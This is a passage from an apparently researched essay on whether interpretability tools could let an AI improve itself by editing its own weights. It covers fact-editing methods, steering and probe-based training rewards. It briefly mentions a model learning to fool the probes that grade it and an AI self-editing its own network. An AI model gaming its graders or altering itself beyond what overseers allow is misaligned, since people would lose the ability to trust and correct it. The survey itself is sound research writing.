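The swaps also worked on intermediate steps. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, describes a model completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the J-space, though not in the prompt or the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6.

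When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions, the model still wrote fluently and did about as well on multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that needed several steps of unwritten reasoning fell to near zero. It did better on maths problems when it could write out its working. In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in good Spanish.

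An AI looking for faults in its own reasoning might therefore be able to leave much of its network unexplained. But the lens shows only what is in the workspace, not how the network produced "spider" or turned it into 8, which someone would need to know to improve those steps. The readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the basic method covers only concepts that fit in a single token. The research also doesn't test how much of the model's performance would remain if the workspace account replaced the computation, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4.

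### Whether a short explanation exists

Better interpretability tools will help only if networks have reasonably compact explanations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that such explanations may not exist. They regarded large networks as complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weak interactions, so no one should expect an account of them that is both faithful and small enough for a person to understand. They thought researchers would learn more by studying large-scale patterns in the activations than by working upward from neurons and circuits.

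A study of the Llama-2 models investigated how they follow an instruction not to use a certain word. Researchers gave a model this instruction, then asked a question to which the forbidden word was the answer. The model's odds of giving the correct answer were more than 1,000 times lower when that answer was forbidden than when a wrong one was.

In the version with 7 billion parameters, 1,057 components write to the final token's running vector, and 35 of them accounted for the suppression. Seven were MLPs, which the researchers set aside because so little was known about how to explain them. The other 28 were attention heads, which behaved quite differently from one another. Even the strongest followed unreliable rules of thumb, and some of them suppressed whatever they attended to. The researchers used this to make the model give a wrong answer. When they forbade the word "floor" and asked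 which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, the model correctly answered "California". When they also described the model as an assistant "from California", it answered "Bay".

The researchers gave up on a full explanation and conjectured that some behaviours may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of predicting them is shorter than running the system. This remains a conjecture for now, because failing to find a short explanation doesn't show that none exists, and proving that none exists is notoriously difficult.

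There is also some evidence that larger models may be less messy. The researchers couldn't find a similar trick for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they wondered whether bigger models use cleaner circuits, as Olah had expected. But they hadn't searched very hard, and by their count the largest Llama-2 used 34 components for the task, almost as many as the smallest. A reader commented that forbidding "California" is an odd request. The model may have been adapting machinery it had learned for something else, so other circuits might not be as messy as this one.

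In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts answers the general form of the objection. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. He accepts that current methods may not deliver the explanations people need, and takes this as a reason to look for better methods.

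Researchers have better access to a neural network than biologists have to an organism, since they can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. But the circuits come from training rather than human design, and complete access doesn't guarantee that they have a short description. An AI might cope with a far longer description than a person could, but if the network's behaviour is irreducible, the AI would still have to run an edited model to find out what it does.

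Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the field's leading groups, to change direction. In March 2025 the team, which Neel Nanda leads, reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful requests of kinds absent from the training data, and it made autoencoder research a lower priority. Autoencoder features have also struggled to beat simpler methods at steering. Later that year the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, towards more modest projects that it could judge by their success on a concrete task. This was a judgement about where effort pays off, and Anthropic has continued to pursue the more ambitious aim.

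### From these scores to a direct edit

A high score means that an explanation reproduces the network as it is. The same explanation can still be bad at predicting how the network will behave after a change, which someone planning a direct edit needs to know.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to activations in the original model and in an error-corrected substitute built for a particular prompt, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which is an angle of about 37 degrees. Over further layers, the predicted direction gradually became less accurate, and the predicted size could be completely wrong, more so with larger transcoders. The graphs were better at ranking how strongly features influence each other. The influence they assigned to one feature over another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect the researchers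 measured by switching the first feature off. That is accurate enough for choosing what to investigate, but far too inaccurate for calculating the result of an edit.

Predicting whether an edit will help is harder when the improvement is small. Suppose a change to GPT-4 would help as much as 5% more pretraining compute. Using the autoencoder's copy of the activations at one layer worsened the model as much as removing 90% of its pretraining compute, so the error in the explanation would be far larger than the improvement it was supposed to predict. The error would cancel out if it were the same before and after the edit, but the results on changed activations suggest that it stops cancelling as the edit's effect passes through many layers.

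Circuit-tracing graphs are a limited guide to editing weights, because each graph describes one prompt, while a changed weight affects every prompt that uses it. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections between features across all prompts and found them harder to interpret, because superposition adds many connections that have no real function. They still worked out how the model adds small numbers. For most other abilities, someone could use today's explanations to pick promising edits, but would have to run the edited model to learn what each one did.

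## Editing a fact, and whether knowing its location helps

Changing a single fact is the simplest test of direct editing. The goal is clear (the model should say "Paris" where it used to say "Seattle"), anyone can check the result, and researchers have a theory of how models recall facts. According to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), most editing research concerns facts because they are the easiest case, and researchers don't yet know whether the findings apply to other things a model learns. The founding experiments, in 2022 and 2023, used models that are tiny by today's standards, but the dispute they started continues.

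### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle" and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
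3. In the last run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more that activation matters.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the running vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the answer to the end of the prompt.

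### One fact, step by step

They then built an editing method on this theory, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a store of paired keys and values, unrelated to the keys and values in attention. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value v is the matrix's output for k, so W k = v.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first need its key. They run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle" and average the neuron activations, which gives k\*. Next they need a value that means "in Paris". Gradient descent searches for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output, with a penalty for changing what the model thinks the Space Needle is. Finally, they change the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

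new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − W k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired value and the current one. C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records which directions keys usually take. It steers the change towards directions that the keys for other facts seldom take.

A small example shows how an edit can set one fact exactly but slightly change others whose keys overlap with it. Suppose keys have two entries and values have one, with W = (2, 1) and k\* = (1, 1) as the key for the Space Needle. The matrix returns 3, which stands for Seattle, and we want 5, for Paris. Suppose also that other keys mostly use the first entry, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), Λ = 2/1.25 = 1.6, and the new W is (2.4, 2.6), which returns exactly 5 for the Space Needle. But for another subject with the key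 (1, 0), the matrix used to return 2 and now returns 2.4. Without C, it would have returned 3.

The theory only helped the researchers choose where in the model to write. They used ordinary optimisation to find the vector to write there, because nobody knows how to compose the vector for "in Paris" by hand.

ROME worked well by the standards of 2022. On GPT-2 XL, the false new answer became more likely than the true old one for essentially all edits, and for 96% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the model still preferred it 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. Plain fine-tuning matched ROME on the edited prompts, but afterward the model preferred the old answer for those similar subjects only 40% of the time. ROME worked best at the middle layers and the last subject token, the location tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues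 took this as evidence that they understood how the model stores facts as well as where.

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, its successor, solves for a whole batch of keys and values together and spreads the change over several layers. It minimises the total squared error instead of requiring each new key to return exactly the right value, which *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies as the main difference between the two methods. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, it handles about 100 times as many edits as other approaches of the time. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that MEMIT takes about nine hours to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

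### Does the trace predict the edit?

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better there than elsewhere. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and edited each with ROME at nine layers. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the right answer's probability the trace restored and how far the edit moved the model towards the new answer.

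The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was close to zero at most layers, and −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked on them.

ROME's success averaged over 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried constrained fine-tuning, where success varied more, and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation, on a contrived task that copied the tracing setup, including its noise.

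Their explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where it is stored. Each layer adds to the running vector, so a strong enough "Paris" written at one layer can outweigh "Seattle" from five or ten others. The best place to change a fact therefore need not be where the network stores it. Nor does a successful edit show that the explanation behind it is correct. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes edits to 16 attention heads that supposedly held a model's concept of truthfulness. With the best possible edits, 16 heads chosen at random often worked just as well.

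This is a problem for the self-improvement argument, which assumes that an AI that knows how its network does something also knows where to intervene. But it doesn't refute the argument. The choice of layer mattered a great deal in these experiments, and although tracing didn't predict the best layer, it did identify the right token to edit at. Hase and colleagues also thought it unlikely that interpretability would never help with editing.

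### A better explanation

Causal tracing may simply have been a poor explanation of how the model recalls facts. It measures which activations affect the output, and the parts with the most direct effect may only fetch and format an answer that other parts looked up earlier. Editing those parts would change the model's output but leave the old fact in place, and a different question could still retrieve it.

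Guo, Syed and colleagues tested this idea in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. One of their datasets pairs athletes with their sports. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and inferred that the layers where accuracy rose quickly were where the lookup happened. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to give each athlete a new sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned parts chosen by causal tracing, parts chosen at random, and the whole model.

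The researchers tested the edits more rigorously than usual, asking about the edited facts in a multiple-choice format and retraining the edited models on half of the old facts to see whether the other half came back. Edits to the lookup layers held up best and had fewer side effects. Edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, as Hase's results would suggest.

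The two findings are consistent. Editing almost any layer is enough to make the model say "Paris" when prompted. Knowing which part does the lookup helps when the change has to hold however the question is asked, which is the kind of change an AI editing itself would want. So a better explanation did lead to better edits, and this is the best evidence here for the self-improvement argument. The evidence is limited, because most of the tests covered sets of 16 or 64 facts and gradient descent still made the change.

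### Facts that should change together

A ROME edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris doesn't produce all the changes that should follow, which include placing it in France and removing it from Seattle's landmarks. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, and MEMIT has the same limitation. This is unsurprising because the edit attaches a new value to the key for "Space Needle", and a prompt that starts from Seattle produces a different key.

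Researchers now test directly whether an edit also changes the facts it implies. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists two such tests, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, which check whether a change reaches related facts and conclusions that take several steps. Older tests covered only the edited prompt, rephrasings of it and unrelated facts. One promising approach replaces the single-fact edit with post-training, which doesn't require knowing where the model stores the fact. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), researchers trained models on stories that put a new fact in context, along with questions that required reasoning from it. The change carried over to related facts better than it did with the methods they compared it to.

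### Thousands of edits

The small leak in the toy example adds up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as ROME and MEMIT edited one fact after another in GPT-J, the model got steadily worse at recalling similar facts that should have stayed the same. It also began to forget earlier edits, though it forgot only a little over a third as many with MEMIT as with ROME.

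*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to stop this. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions that those keys hardly use, called the null space, and allows changes only in those directions. In the toy example, if every fact worth keeping has a key along the first entry, only the second entry of W may change. If we ignore a term that keeps updates small, the new W is (2, 3). The Space Needle gets the intended 5, and the subject with the key (1, 0) still gets exactly 2.

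After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. On GPT-J, MEMIT already reached 98.6%, so the advantage depends on the model. The protection is also incomplete, since Llama 3's score on similar facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only if they leave some directions entirely unused. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites work that measured the resulting leak and found that it accumulates.

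Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then kept going:

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

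The figures give the share of edited facts for which the model prefers the new answer to the old one, so a model that retained neither would score about 50%. GPT-J's recovery is odd, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether it was real or an artefact of the test. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Edited models also wrote incoherent text, though a bug in the published code may partly explain this.

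AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the running vector, and the method's algebra doesn't account for this rescaling. An explanation that is accurate for one architecture can therefore be a poor guide to editing another that looks nearly the same.

The usual tests can miss this sort of damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) ran five pairings of model and editing method with their published settings. After 1,000 edits, three of the five scored no better than guessing on MMLU, even though every edit still counted as a success and unrelated facts appeared intact. In a gentler run using a light form of fine-tuning, the MMLU score didn't change, but the model became less discriminating about which retrieved documents to follow over its own memory,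 on facts that nobody had edited. The measure of how much its reliance on the documents varied fell by 36%.

### Tests closer to ordinary use

Even the success rates for single edits depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers, then tested them as they would any question-answering system. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama 2, compared with about 96% on the usual tests.

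Two testing practices caused most of the difference. Older tests gave the model the correct preceding words at each step, so a model that had to produce "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" was given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it had to supply "Röntgen". They also cut off the output at the length of the right answer. When an edited model had to stop by itself, it often kept repeating the name or added something false. With Llama 3 and ROME, removing the cutoff reduced the success rate from 95% to 48%.

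The 38.5% average slightly understates how well direct editing works, because two of the six methods add an outside memory instead of changing existing weights, and they scored very poorly. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, about the same as fine-tuning at 61.1%. But after 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on all three models tested. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, but it destroyed most of the models' unrelated knowledge.

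Much the same group then asked whether fine-tuning had been tested fairly. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) noticed that editing researchers usually trained on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved to the next and never came back, whereas ordinary fine-tuning cycles through all the examples many times. Switching to repeated cycling alone raised one method's success on Mistral, a 7-billion-weight model, from 41% to 100% on a standard test. Training on several facts at once also did less harm to general abilities. They report that the final version sustains 100,000 edits without such harm and works on models of up to 72 billion weights, but it has to keep revisiting old edits. When edits arrive strictly one at a time, most methods still struggle by 6,000 edits, according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026).

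They also searched for the best location by brute force, fine-tuning five different parts of each of Llama 3's 32 layers, 160 places in all. Fine-tuning instilled the new facts at nearly every place, as Hase's results suggest it would, but the places differed in how well edits survived rephrasing and how much general ability remained. The best was in layer 22 for Llama 3 and layer 6 for Qwen2.5, and the locations recommended by earlier editing methods were often worse. Location therefore matters, but it is still unclear whether understanding the mechanism beats trying every layer, because Guo and colleagues compared their lookup layers with random and traced ones rather than with the best of a full sweep.

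## Edits that raise ability

A factual edit changes a model's answer to one question. Neel Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that ROME, a method for making such edits, drowns out the old answer rather than deleting it. The self-improvement argument depends on edits that make a model better at a whole kind of task, such as writing proofs. Such an edit might add an ability that the model lacks, or it might only elicit one, which means bringing out an ability that the model already has but doesn't reliably use. Elicitation is limited because once a model makes full use of what it learned in training, any further progress has to come from somewhere else.

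An edit that makes a model succeed more often is easy to mistake for one that gives it a new ability, since a model that fails a problem may still solve it occasionally. If it succeeds on 2% of attempts, it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. An edit that raised its success rate from 2% to 60% would look like a new ability on an ordinary test, even though the model could already solve the problem some of the time.

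### How steering works

Most of the relevant experiments use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. The simplest way to get the vector is called difference-in-means. Researchers run the model on texts that have some property and on texts that don't, record the activations at one layer, and compute

v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

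They usually rescale v to length 1. Then, as the model writes, they replace the running vector h at that layer with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. If the two means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). With α = 10, an activation of (1, 2) becomes (7, 10).

Steering adds the same vector v whatever the question is, so v can't calculate an answer. The later layers still do all the computation that depends on the question, using the same weights as before. But steering can activate parts of the network that were idle. Suppose a neuron outputs x − 3, or zero if that is negative, and x is always between 0 and 2, so the neuron always outputs zero. If steering adds 3 to x, the neuron instead passes the original value of x to the rest of the network. Its weights already made this possible, so this is elicitation, even if nobody had ever seen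 the model do it.

Editing the weights is less restrictive. An altered weight matrix can respond differently to different inputs, so the edit could in principle add a new calculation.

### Truthful answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues made an early attempt to steer a model towards more truthful answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people with common misconceptions tend to get wrong. They fed questions paired with true or false answers to the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, and trained a simple classifier on each attention head's output to tell which answers were true. The best classifier was right on 83.3% of the pairs it hadn't seen.

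Li and colleagues report that classifiers reading the model's activations were correct 40 percentage points more often than the model's own answers. They describe this as a gap between "knowing" and "telling". The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because a classifier can be right half the time by guessing at random, while a model writing its own answer cannot.

To close the gap, they shifted the output of the heads with the best classifiers:

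new head output = head output + α σ θ

Here θ is the "truthful" direction for that head and σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along it. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Finding the heads and directions took a few hundred examples, far fewer than reinforcement learning needs.

A model that answers "I have no comment" to every question never says anything false, so Li and colleagues also measured how informative the answers were. They found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. The improvement was smaller on three other benchmarks. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand what the shift does inside the model. Later work found that randomly chosen heads often work just as well, which suggests that the choice of heads mattered less than it seemed. Still, LLaMA presumably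 learned the correct answers in pretraining, since a few hundred examples could hardly have taught it so much about the world.

### Reasoning without new weights

Reasoning is a more demanding test. A "thinking model" is a language model that has learned in post-training to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its base model, which has had only pretraining, usually does much worse at hard mathematics. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering could make up the difference in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

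The researchers first looked for the kinds of reasoning steps that thinking models take. They collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning on exam questions, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained sparse autoencoders with between 5 and 50 features, far fewer than is usual. With so few features, each had to represent a broad type of sentence. Another language model then named the types, which included "Problem Decomposition" and "Answer Declarations". Between 10 and 20 types described the reasoning fairly well.

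The autoencoder's directions describe how sentences differ, but adding one of them won't necessarily make a model write that type of sentence. So Venhoff and colleagues used gradient descent to find a vector for each type that made the base model more likely to continue as the thinking model had. They also trained one general vector on randomly chosen reasoning, to capture what all the reasoning has in common.

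The two models were then run together on new problems. The base model generated the text, and the thinking model processed it as it was produced. At each token, the thinking model's activations indicated which type of step should come next, and the matching vector was added to the base model. The base model's weights did not change.

These are the results of the first version on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column divides the gain from steering by the gap between the base model and the thinking model.

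| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Steered | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

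In the best case, steering affected only 12% of the tokens. GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, was less informative because the larger base models already scored above 90%. Llama had more room to improve, and steering raised its GSM8K score from 37.8% to 63.4%, more than half of the way to its thinking model's score. Steering hardly changed Llama's score on competition problems. That is what one would expect if steering can only use abilities the model already has, though Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the vectors for smaller models may have been less clean.

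A problem from the 2026 revision illustrates what the vectors do. The task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model got it wrong. The steered model first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, rechecked the constraints and tried a = 8, b = −8, c = 1. These values satisfy the condition and give 17, the right answer. The vectors made the model more likely to break up the problem, calculate and check, but the ability to do the algebra came from the base model.

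### How much the explanation contributed

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use reasoning skills it already learned in pretraining. They argue that about fifteen vectors can't hold the solutions to hundreds of different problems, so the solutions must come from the base model. This is a strong argument that the vectors elicit individual steps the base model could already perform, but choosing the next step is also a skill, and here the thinking model supplied it.

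The revised version separates thinking models by how they learned to reason. For models that came from reinforcement learning, steering recovered about 76% of the gap while touching roughly 5 to 12% of the tokens. For distilled models, which learn by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, it recovered only about 11%. Imitating a stronger model may therefore add something that the base model lacks. (Or the method may just suit those models badly. The first version recovered more than half of the gap for the two larger distilled models, so the figure clearly depends on the set-up.)

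It is less clear that the gains came from understanding the types of reasoning. In the QwQ experiment, the general vector, which amounts to "write like a thinking model", raised the base model from 63.4% to 76.8% on its own. That is 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Adding vectors for randomly chosen types of step brought the score to 77.8%, and adding random directions brought it to 77.2%, so using the right vectors at the right moments added about 7 points. This is probably a real effect but not a huge one, since the same base model scored 59.4% in one row of the table and 63.4% in another.

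The method's drawback as a way to improve a model is that it needs an existing thinking model to run alongside the base model. In the first version's tests, the steered model never beat the thinking model. It also had the thinking model's help in choosing words, because the system tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the thinking model gave the highest probability. A developer who has the thinking model would just use it. The experiment would matter much more for self-improvement if someone found the vectors *without* first training a thinking model, because steering could then replace some of the reinforcement learning. It still wouldn't replace pretraining, which on this account is the source of most of the skills.

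### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

An edit that only elicits what a model can already do should be compared with simply asking the model to do it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) made this comparison with 500 concepts on two small Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

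The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a low score on any one of them lowers the result sharply. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, while one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. A model that talks about bridges regardless of the question therefore gets 0 overall.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could *detect* a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

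| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting won easily, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. The last row is the most relevant to the self-improvement argument because a linear classifier finds a direction that identifies a concept almost perfectly, yet steering the model along that direction barely changes what it does with the concept. Hase and colleagues found something similar with facts, where tracing a fact to a layer gave almost no information about which layer to edit.

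With every method Wu and colleagues tested, stronger steering also made the model worse at following instructions. An edit meant to raise ability helps overall only if its gains outweigh this loss.

AxBench is only indirect evidence about ability, because the models could already mention a bridge, and a prompt is a natural way to request it. It also doesn't rule out better autoencoder results. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels for the autoencoder's features were often shallow, tied to particular words rather than to broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised data to select and label the features and got close to LoRA's score, so the original verdict on autoencoders looks too harsh. But LoRA itself was well behind prompting in the original comparison, and the new method needs supervised examples, whereas autoencoders are appealing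 partly because they find features without any.

### Explanations that guide post-training

Researchers can also use an explanation to decide what further training should teach, while gradient descent still changes the weights. Two methods from 2025 do this to keep unwanted traits out of a model. Anthropic's persona vectors method derives a steering vector for a trait such as flattery, then adds it to the activations during fine-tuning. Because the vector pushes the model towards flattery, the training data puts less pressure on the weights to move that way, and the model flatters less once the vector is removed. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen directions from the activations throughout training, so the model has to learn the task without relying on those concepts. Both methods give developers more control over what a model learns, but neither is meant to make it more capable.

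In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, looks forward to "surgical edits" and to AI systems that people design intentionally, as they do software. These are aims, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in them. Its most relevant experiment so far is more modest, and the company reported the figures itself.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce the number of false claims in the long answers of Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and checking facts is slow and expensive. Their idea was to read the score from the model's own activations:

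1. A stronger model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false.
2. The researchers trained small classifiers, or probes, on Gemma's activations to reproduce those labels. One probe finds factual claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
3. When a claim looked doubtful, Gemma had to decide whether to keep, withdraw or correct it.
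4. Two further probes judged the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning used their scores to train Gemma. These probes read a frozen copy of the original model, which made it harder for Gemma to learn to fool them.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained Gemma model writing more accurately by itself. Another 13 came from the corrections, and 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The 58% also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections each time and keeping the one the probes scored highest. Gemma without this training improved by very roughly 30% when the researchers gave it the same monitoring and inserted its corrections.

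This looks like elicitation too. When Gemma graded its own corrections in words, it chose much worse than the probes, by nearly 15 points with 256 candidates. So the activations contained information about which corrections were good that its written grades didn't reflect. The trained model scored about the same as before on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The largest change was a two-point drop on MMLU.

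The saving is more interesting for the self-improvement argument. The researchers estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and cost about $3,800 with the probes. If this holds for other tasks that are hard to check, probes on an AI's own activations could make its post-training much cheaper. However, the probes had to learn from a stronger model's labels, and they show only that Gemma's activations separate good corrections from bad ones, not how. Prasad and colleagues concede that the mechanism behind the improvement is still unclear. This is far from mature interpretability, and the change to the model still came from training.

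### What adding an ability would look like

A convincing demonstration would start from a failure that better prompting, many attempts and brief fine-tuning can't fix. Suppose a model gets almost no five-digit multiplications right without writing out its working. Researchers trace the calculation and find that the model computes the digits well but loses the carries between them. They work out which weight changes would preserve the carries, predict the new accuracy, and then make the changes. The edited model multiplies new pairs of numbers correctly, without help from a second model, and does everything else as well as before.

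Li and colleagues' result doesn't qualify, because the model's activations already separated true answers from false ones. Venhoff and colleagues' steered model needed a stronger model to guide it, and in 2025 they left the question of how to induce genuinely new reasoning abilities to future work. Researchers have also added extra "register" tokens to image models without retraining. These come closer in one respect, because they repair a known fault in a finished network.

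The prediction matters as much as the score. A developer could instead use gradient descent to train only the weights that handle carries on a million worked multiplications until the model answered correctly. The model might well gain the ability, and the explanation would have helped by showing which weights to train, but the model would have learned the method from the examples. The developer would then want to know how much longer it would have taken to fine-tune the whole model on the same examples.

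## Rewriting parts of a network as code or hand-set weights

Direct edits keep most of a network's trained weights. Rewriting replaces some of them with code or hand-set weights, and RicG's 2023 post depends on this step.

### Hand-built curve detectors

One of the earliest rewrites was of part of InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues traced how the network builds these neurons from earlier ones that respond to lines and edges (*Curve Circuits*, 2021). Chris Olah, one of the researchers, then wrote a small Python program that set the weights of a new network on the same principles, without copying them from the original. The rebuilt part covered hundreds of neurons over five layers.

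The researchers showed both networks artificial curves of many sizes and angles, and the hand-built neurons responded roughly as the trained ones did. That result would be hard to get without understanding the main algorithm. But the hand-built version handled colours and textures poorly, and a curve detector has to ignore these in photographs. Matching the original on clean artificial curves is also a much easier test than replacing it inside the classifier.

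The explanation was also incomplete. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found more curve detectors that were not visible in single neurons. Some neurons also mixed several features, so a pure curve detector couldn't fully replace them.

### Programs extracted from small networks

Building curve detectors by hand took a lot of expert work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, has four stages:

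1. Train the smallest network that gets a task completely right.
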